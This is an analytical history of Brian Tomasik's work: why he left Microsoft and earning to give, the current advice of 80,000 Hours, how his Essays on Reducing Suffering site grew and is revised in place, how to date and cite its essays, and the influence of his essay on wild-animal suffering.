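Tomasik began planning the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) before he left his job. According to Timelines, he opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to choose its name. FRI dates its founding to the same month. Tomasik left Microsoft that October, years earlier than his forecast on Felicifia had implied.

Tomasik gives two reasons for leaving Microsoft. He had too many topics to study before he could tell where his donations would do good, and people kept telling him that his writing and thinking were good enough to be his main work. The first reason is a difficulty for earning to give in general. He writes in the essay that pay in the private sector may be 3, 5 or 15 times higher than at nonprofits, but that one use of a donation can be 20, 50 or 100 times more cost-effective than another. If so, a donor may do more good by researching where to give than by earning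 more. He notes, however, that a donor could stay in the job and pay experts to do this research.

Tomasik had already shown signs of the second reason in the 2012 interview. While still donating from his Microsoft salary, he told Wiblin that creating the website was "the best thing I've ever done" for its cost. At FRI he wrote essays and papers, hired the first full-time employee and raised the whole budget for 2015, asking other people for the kind of donations he used to make. He also returned to commercial software for a time in 2015, building a model for the company FlyHomes that predicted house prices in Seattle.

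The essay now matches his choice. In a section headed "Don't earn to give if your talent lies elsewhere", Tomasik advises extraordinary people to work where they are extraordinary and let the funding follow. He says this has been his own experience, but that is weak evidence, since talented people who never found funding are less likely to be giving such advice. He accepts that some people may have to fund their own projects because few donors share their values, although he doubts this happens often.

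He had also exempted the exceptionally talented in 2007, but his main concern then was that readers would overrate themselves. In the essay he reasons that one high earner can support many other workers, so most altruists should probably do something other than earn. He also reasons that people should earn if good charities lack money, and work directly if there are too few good charities to fund. In 2015 he reported that most of the organisations he supported were still short of money.

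### The current advice of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has also moved away from earning to give. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, 80,000 Hours president William MacAskill later admitted that pushing the idea heavily had been "a marketing strategy". The organization now says that earning to give is not typically the best way to make an impact, though many people should consider it. It recommends earning to give mainly to people who are well suited to a high-earning job and have no equally good way to work on a problem directly, or who are unsure which problems matter most and want to be free to change where they give. Like Tomasik in 2007, it uses possible donations as a baseline for judging other careers.

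Its main example is Kaufman, who could give $125,000 a year from a $250,000 salary at Google, while the head of a nonprofit might earn $65,000. 80,000 Hours says this could pay several such people, but on these figures it pays fewer than two. It also warns that there may have been no good candidates who needed the money. It suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather have your work or your donation, which is simpler than tracing a chain of vacancies and uses what the organisation already knows. In 2022, Kaufman made the same move as Tomasik, leaving Google for a project to detect new pandemics early.

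Tomasik and 80,000 Hours differ more over harmful jobs. Tomasik argues that if an employer does slight harm, some of that harm would happen whoever took the job, though he would still avoid the worst industries. He warns that companies that speed up risky technologies, including AI, may do enough harm to cancel much of the good that donations do, but he does not discuss whether this applies to his own machine-learning work at Microsoft. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm. It cites as a cautionary example Sam Bankman-Fried, the former Felicifia visitor, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated goal of earning to give. 80,000 Hours had featured him on the same page until FTX collapsed and billions of dollars in customers' money went missing.

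## How did the site grow, and how are its essays revised?

For its first seven years, Essays on Reducing Suffering was a spare-time project with a modest readership. Tomasik kept adding essays and rewriting old ones, and he changed the site's software twice, partly to make editing easier. He revises essays in place, which keeps them closer to his current views but makes it hard to tell when he wrote a given sentence.

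### Readers and range

In his 2012 interview with Wiblin, Tomasik said the site had received 120,000 unique visits since 2007, including about 23,000 in 2012, or about 120 a day. The last two figures don't match, because 80,000 Hours published the interview on 10 November, and 23,000 visits over the 315 days to that date is about 73 a day. Perhaps Tomasik's count stopped in July, since 120 visits a day would reach 23,000 in about 192 days, or perhaps he took the daily figure from a busier period.

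The difference affects how fast the site seems to have been growing. The other 97,000 visits, spread over 2007 to 2011, average about 53 a day, so daily readership in 2012 was either a little over a third higher than that or more than double it.

According to the history page of Essays on Reducing Suffering, the site had about 145 unique page views a day by 2013, though Tomasik thinks his own visits may have inflated this by up to 5–10%. This figure is not evidence of growth since 2012, because unique page views are counted differently from visits. Someone who opens three essays in one visit normally counts as one visit but three unique page views. The history page has no traffic figures for later years.

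In July 2026, Tomasik's home page listed 212 titles under subject headings: 81 on animals, 37 on consciousness, 36 on ethics, 30 on altruism, 17 on the future and 11 on science. About ten are videos, interviews and the like, and at least one is by somebody else, which leaves roughly 200 essays. The total excludes nine pieces in a separate section for other writers and anything on the "Additional Essays" page. The EA Forum entry's figure of "over 130 articles" is probably an older count.

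Many of the essays on animals are about narrow practical questions. Six deal with food scraps, including one on how to dispose of them while causing the least invertebrate suffering, and three deal with wastewater. These subjects follow from the expected-value reasoning in Tomasik's 2008 interview, which implies that a compost heap could matter more than most people think. In other essays he asks whether bivalves can suffer, whether altruists should borrow to invest, and why physics exists.

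The home page makes it hard to tell how much Tomasik changed the site in 2025 and 2026. The newest dated item is an interview from 2022, but most titles have no date. He says that most of his work on the site is now adding to and revising existing articles, and he could have revised dozens of them without changing the list of titles.

### To WordPress and back

While Pearce and Evans hosted the site, Tomasik wrote its pages in HTML by hand. To change a word, he edited the file in a text editor and uploaded it with a separate program. Pearce or Evans helped when something went wrong.

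In September and October 2014, Tomasik moved the site to WordPress, a system for building and editing websites in a browser. Editing in the browser saved only a few seconds each time, but he might make many small edits in a day. He also wanted more professional-looking pages and practice with software he already used for another site. Add-on programs called plugins gave him automatic tables of contents and footnotes that appear when a reader hovers over their markers. WordPress also came with an RSS feed, which tells subscribers about new pages.

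Tomasik replaced utilitarian-essays.com with reducing-suffering.org six years after he had retitled the site. Some of his reasons were the same as in 2008, but he also feared that naive utilitarianism could harm society by making people more Machiavellian. Others had told him that a .com address looked odd for non-commercial work. When he created a few test advertisements, Google AdWords wrongly classified the old site, because of its name, as a business selling essays that students could plagiarise, and he had to ask for a manual check. This did little harm because he wasn't advertising regularly, but he thought casual observers might have made the same mistake.

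By 2018 Tomasik was tired of WordPress. It turned straight quotation marks into curly ones, which sometimes faced the wrong way and spoiled code samples. He had installed a plugin to prevent this, but an update to it took his websites down in April 2018. Late that year WordPress introduced a new default editor and began to "clean up" his HTML in ways that sometimes broke his pages.

By mid-January 2019, Tomasik had mostly finished returning the site to pages written entirely by hand, which often loaded in less than half the time. He gave up the RSS feed, partly to have one less thing to maintain.

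### Revision in place

Tomasik usually revises an essay by editing the existing page instead of publishing a separate new version. He calls the website "an external storage device for my own brain", because he would otherwise forget some of his past reasoning. Storing his reasoning there makes changing his mind about a question laborious, because he has to update the essays that depend on it, and he often doesn't finish. He warns that he may disagree with things he wrote a few years or even a few months ago.

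Each article has a "First published" date, which normally stays fixed, and a "Last nontrivial update" date. Tomasik changes the second after a revision such as rewriting a paragraph, but not after correcting a few typos. He explains on his current page about the site that the update date means only that he edited something. He may not have reread the rest, so an essay with a recent date can still contain information that went out of date years ago.

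Tomasik leaves old views in place mainly because he lacks time, but he also sees some value in them. He finds it interesting that "different versions of myself" wrote different parts of the site. He is also not sure that his current views are always better, since he sometimes returns to ones he had abandoned.

The essays have no comment section or RSS feed. Tomasik thinks a feed wouldn't be very useful, because it would mostly miss his revisions and because he considers most of his new pages "half-baked or niche". Readers can follow him on Facebook and Twitter, where he posts the few articles he thinks are high-quality. For everything else, he suggests coming back every few years to look for unfamiliar articles or sections. Readers who want to find updates sooner can search the site for the current year and month, which should match the date line at the top of recently updated pages.

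Readers send Tomasik corrections. Pablo Stafforini and others have pointed out typos, and in 2022 Niplav Yushtun sent a long list covering many pages. Some feedback also affects his arguments. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik considers the objection that animals would kill themselves if their lives were so bad. He replies that hens in battery cages rarely seem to do so either, although their lives may well not be worth living. He then credits Howie Lempel with the point that caged animals may be less able to hurt themselves than free ones, which weakens the reply.

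Tomasik advises people with a lot to say to publish their own posts, and says he can probably link to them. The philosopher Michael Plant published his criticism of Tomasik this way in *The unproven and unprovable case for net wild animal suffering*, which argues that nobody can show whether wild animals have good lives on balance, because nobody knows how many hours of eating grass would make up for five minutes of being eaten alive. Tomasik replied on his own site, and Plant added a link to the reply. Because each wrote a separate piece, readers can follow this dispute more easily than one that Tomasik settles by rewriting a paragraph without announcing the change.

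### Two versions of one page

In *About this site*, Tomasik (2018) gave two main reasons for not allowing comments. The first, which he admitted was partly selfish, was that comments would make the site seem less academic and more like a blog, which readers would trust less. The second was that he would feel bad about not replying.

In the current version, he keeps the second reason and drops the first. He adds that a site without comments is technically simpler because it needs no database. This would have been a weak argument in September 2018, when he still used WordPress and could have enabled comments easily. He also drops the comparison between his way of handling feedback and academic peer review.

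Other passages have hardly changed. In 2018 Tomasik wrote that recently updated pieces "may still contain" outdated information, and he now writes that they "often still contain" it. The advice on citing his articles is new. He once refused comments partly to look more academic, but the current page does not include this.

### How to date and cite the essays

The essay on making money shows how hard it can be for a historian to date passages on the site. Tomasik dates its first publication to 2006, but it includes a table of nonprofit salaries from around 2014 and two remarks that begin "As of 2015". He also mentions the many promises companies made in 2015 and 2016 to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and looks back on his years at Microsoft, where he started in 2009. Citing these passages as "Tomasik (2006)" would misdate them by up to a decade.

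They are easy to spot because they refer to events with known dates. A general argument doesn't mention such events, so the essay's date could not show who first argued for earning to give.

The update date can also make an essay's text look newer than it is. Another copy of the essay, apparently from the site's WordPress years, already has the salary table. Its main argument matches the February 2021 copy almost word for word, so Tomasik's last nontrivial update, in November 2019, seems to have left most of the argument unchanged. His 2007 newspaper column avoids this problem because the comments added in 2014 are separate from the original text.

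He discusses several ways to cite pages that keep changing. If a scholar must choose one year, Tomasik slightly prefers the year of first publication, because it stays the same and he often wrote most of the material around then. However, using that year makes later additions look older than they are. If scholars use the year of the last update instead, two of them could cite the same essay as "Tomasik (2015)" and "Tomasik (2017)", and their readers might look for two essays.

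A third method is to give both years, as in "Tomasik (2015–2017)". Tomasik tries to do this when citing other people's work, but he isn't sure that formal publications allow it, and the second year can still change. His 2015 journal article cites his own page on the number of wild animals in a similar form, as "[2009] 2014".

When Tomasik cites Wikipedia articles and his own essays, he now uses the title in place of the year. This avoids labeling many different works "Tomasik (2013)", but it doesn't show when he wrote them. He admits that there is "no perfect solution".

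None of these methods identifies the exact wording a scholar read. Wikipedia has the same problem, but it keeps earlier versions of its articles public. The safest reference to one of Tomasik's essays includes the date of access and a link to an archived copy.

### "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" since 2009

Tomasik put "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" on utilitarian-essays.com in July 2009, under the pen name Alan Dawrst. He calls his 2007 essay on the predominance of suffering in nature an earlier, slightly different version of it. An undated Spanish translation at the Center on Long-Term Risk cites his work under the pen name and includes a table of animal populations that is missing from the current English text. The table lists 24 billion livestock and 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ insects. For fish, it has only a note that the figure is still to come. In the current text, Tomasik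 refers readers to a separate essay on numbers.

In November 2015 the journal *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* published a revised version under his real name. It is less personal than the current web version. On the web, Tomasik writes that he would rather not exist than be born an insect, struggle for a few weeks, and die of dehydration or in a spider's web. In the journal, he writes that "there are reasons to think" it would be better not to exist. To support his belief that most animals suffer more than they enjoy, he also writes on the web that he would give up several years of his life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. The journal version leaves this out. The journal wording sounds more objective, but the web version shows more clearly how much his argument depends on his own sense of how bad such a death would be.

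In both versions, Tomasik acknowledges that the vast number of insects would matter less if animals with larger brains or more nerve tissue for pain have more intense feelings. Arepo had raised a similar objection on Felicifia in 2010. Both versions are later than that, so they don't show whether Tomasik had thought of the point by 2009 or added it after the debate.

A mathematical correction has since widened the differences between the two versions. Both quote a theorem from Ng's 1995 article on welfare biology. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering have costs for an animal that follow the same kind of curve. From this he concluded that evolution produces more total suffering than enjoyment, because many more animals are born than survive. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng showed that the proof contains an error and that the conclusion needs a stronger assumption.

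Tomasik has added a note about this to the web version of *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, which he last edited on 24 May 2020. He says he has not looked into the issue in depth. The journal version, on which a 2018 French translation was based, still has the uncorrected theorem. The error removes one support for his conclusion but not the main one, which is that most animals die very young and often painfully.

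The correction also helps to explain a request on the EA Forum, where a post of *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* contains only the summary. Tomasik asks people not to repost the full essay because more copies are harder to update. This protects readers from old mistakes but leaves historians fewer old copies to study.

### Evidence of the essay's influence

Academics cited the essay while it was still a self-published web page. Oscar Horta did so in 2010, and Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka in 2013. Later books that cite the journal version include Alasdair Cochrane's *Sentientist Politics* (2018), Kyle Johannsen's *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020) and Catia Faria's *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022).

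These citations show that philosophers working on the subject knew the essay and thought it worth discussing, but not that it persuaded them. Johannsen rejects Tomasik's argument that destroying habitats could be justified because it prevents animals from being born into bad lives. Horta had been corresponding with Tomasik since 2008, so he could have learned Tomasik's views without the essay. The academic discussion began before the essay. In the journal version, Tomasik lists earlier work going back to Steve Sapontzis in 1984.

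The Foundational Research Institute's *Research Plans 2016* gives the essay the strongest praise, calling it "seminal" and crediting it with inspiring "numerous animal activists, effective altruists and academics" to make wild-animal suffering their priority. It adds that the essay and writings by Ng, Pearce and Horta led to a growing new movement.

FRI was not a neutral judge, since Tomasik had co-founded it and the document was an appeal for $180,000 over two years, partly to pay for his own position as lead researcher. The document names none of the people he inspired. It also places the 2009 publication at reducing-suffering.org, a domain he did not adopt until 2014.

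The plans are better evidence than the praise. In the essay, Tomasik had called for research into how often wild animals feel hunger, cold and fear, and warned against spreading life to other planets. FRI proposed to study how often animals are hungry or cold, and to survey whether vegetarians and environmentalists favour making other planets habitable. It planned up to three full-time posts under Tomasik's supervision, if it could raise the money. The essay's agenda had therefore become a work programme, though at an organisation where he was in charge of research.

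Peter Singer is a more independent source. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Walker (2023) asked him on 26 April 2023 whether he agreed with Tomasik that we should abolish wild-animal suffering. Singer thought "abolish" was too strong but agreed that people should try to reduce it. He had left the subject out of the original *Animal Liberation* because it seemed "far-fetched and bizarre" when humans were treating animals so badly. He said he included it in the new edition, *Animal Liberation Now*, because of "people like Brian and Oscar Horta, and now Catia Faria", whose work had helped make it a significant part of animal ethics.

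This is a notable change for Singer, who said in 1973 that wildlife should be left alone. Tomasik quotes and disputes that answer in the essay. But Singer did not mention the essay, and Walker had brought up Tomasik's name in the question. Singer had cited both Tomasik and Horta in a 2015 book, though, so he was not crediting them only because Walker prompted him. He shares their concern more than he shares Tomasik's conclusions about habitats. He recommended giving up fish and keeping cats indoors at night, and wanted the animal movement to avoid direct conflict with environmentalists.
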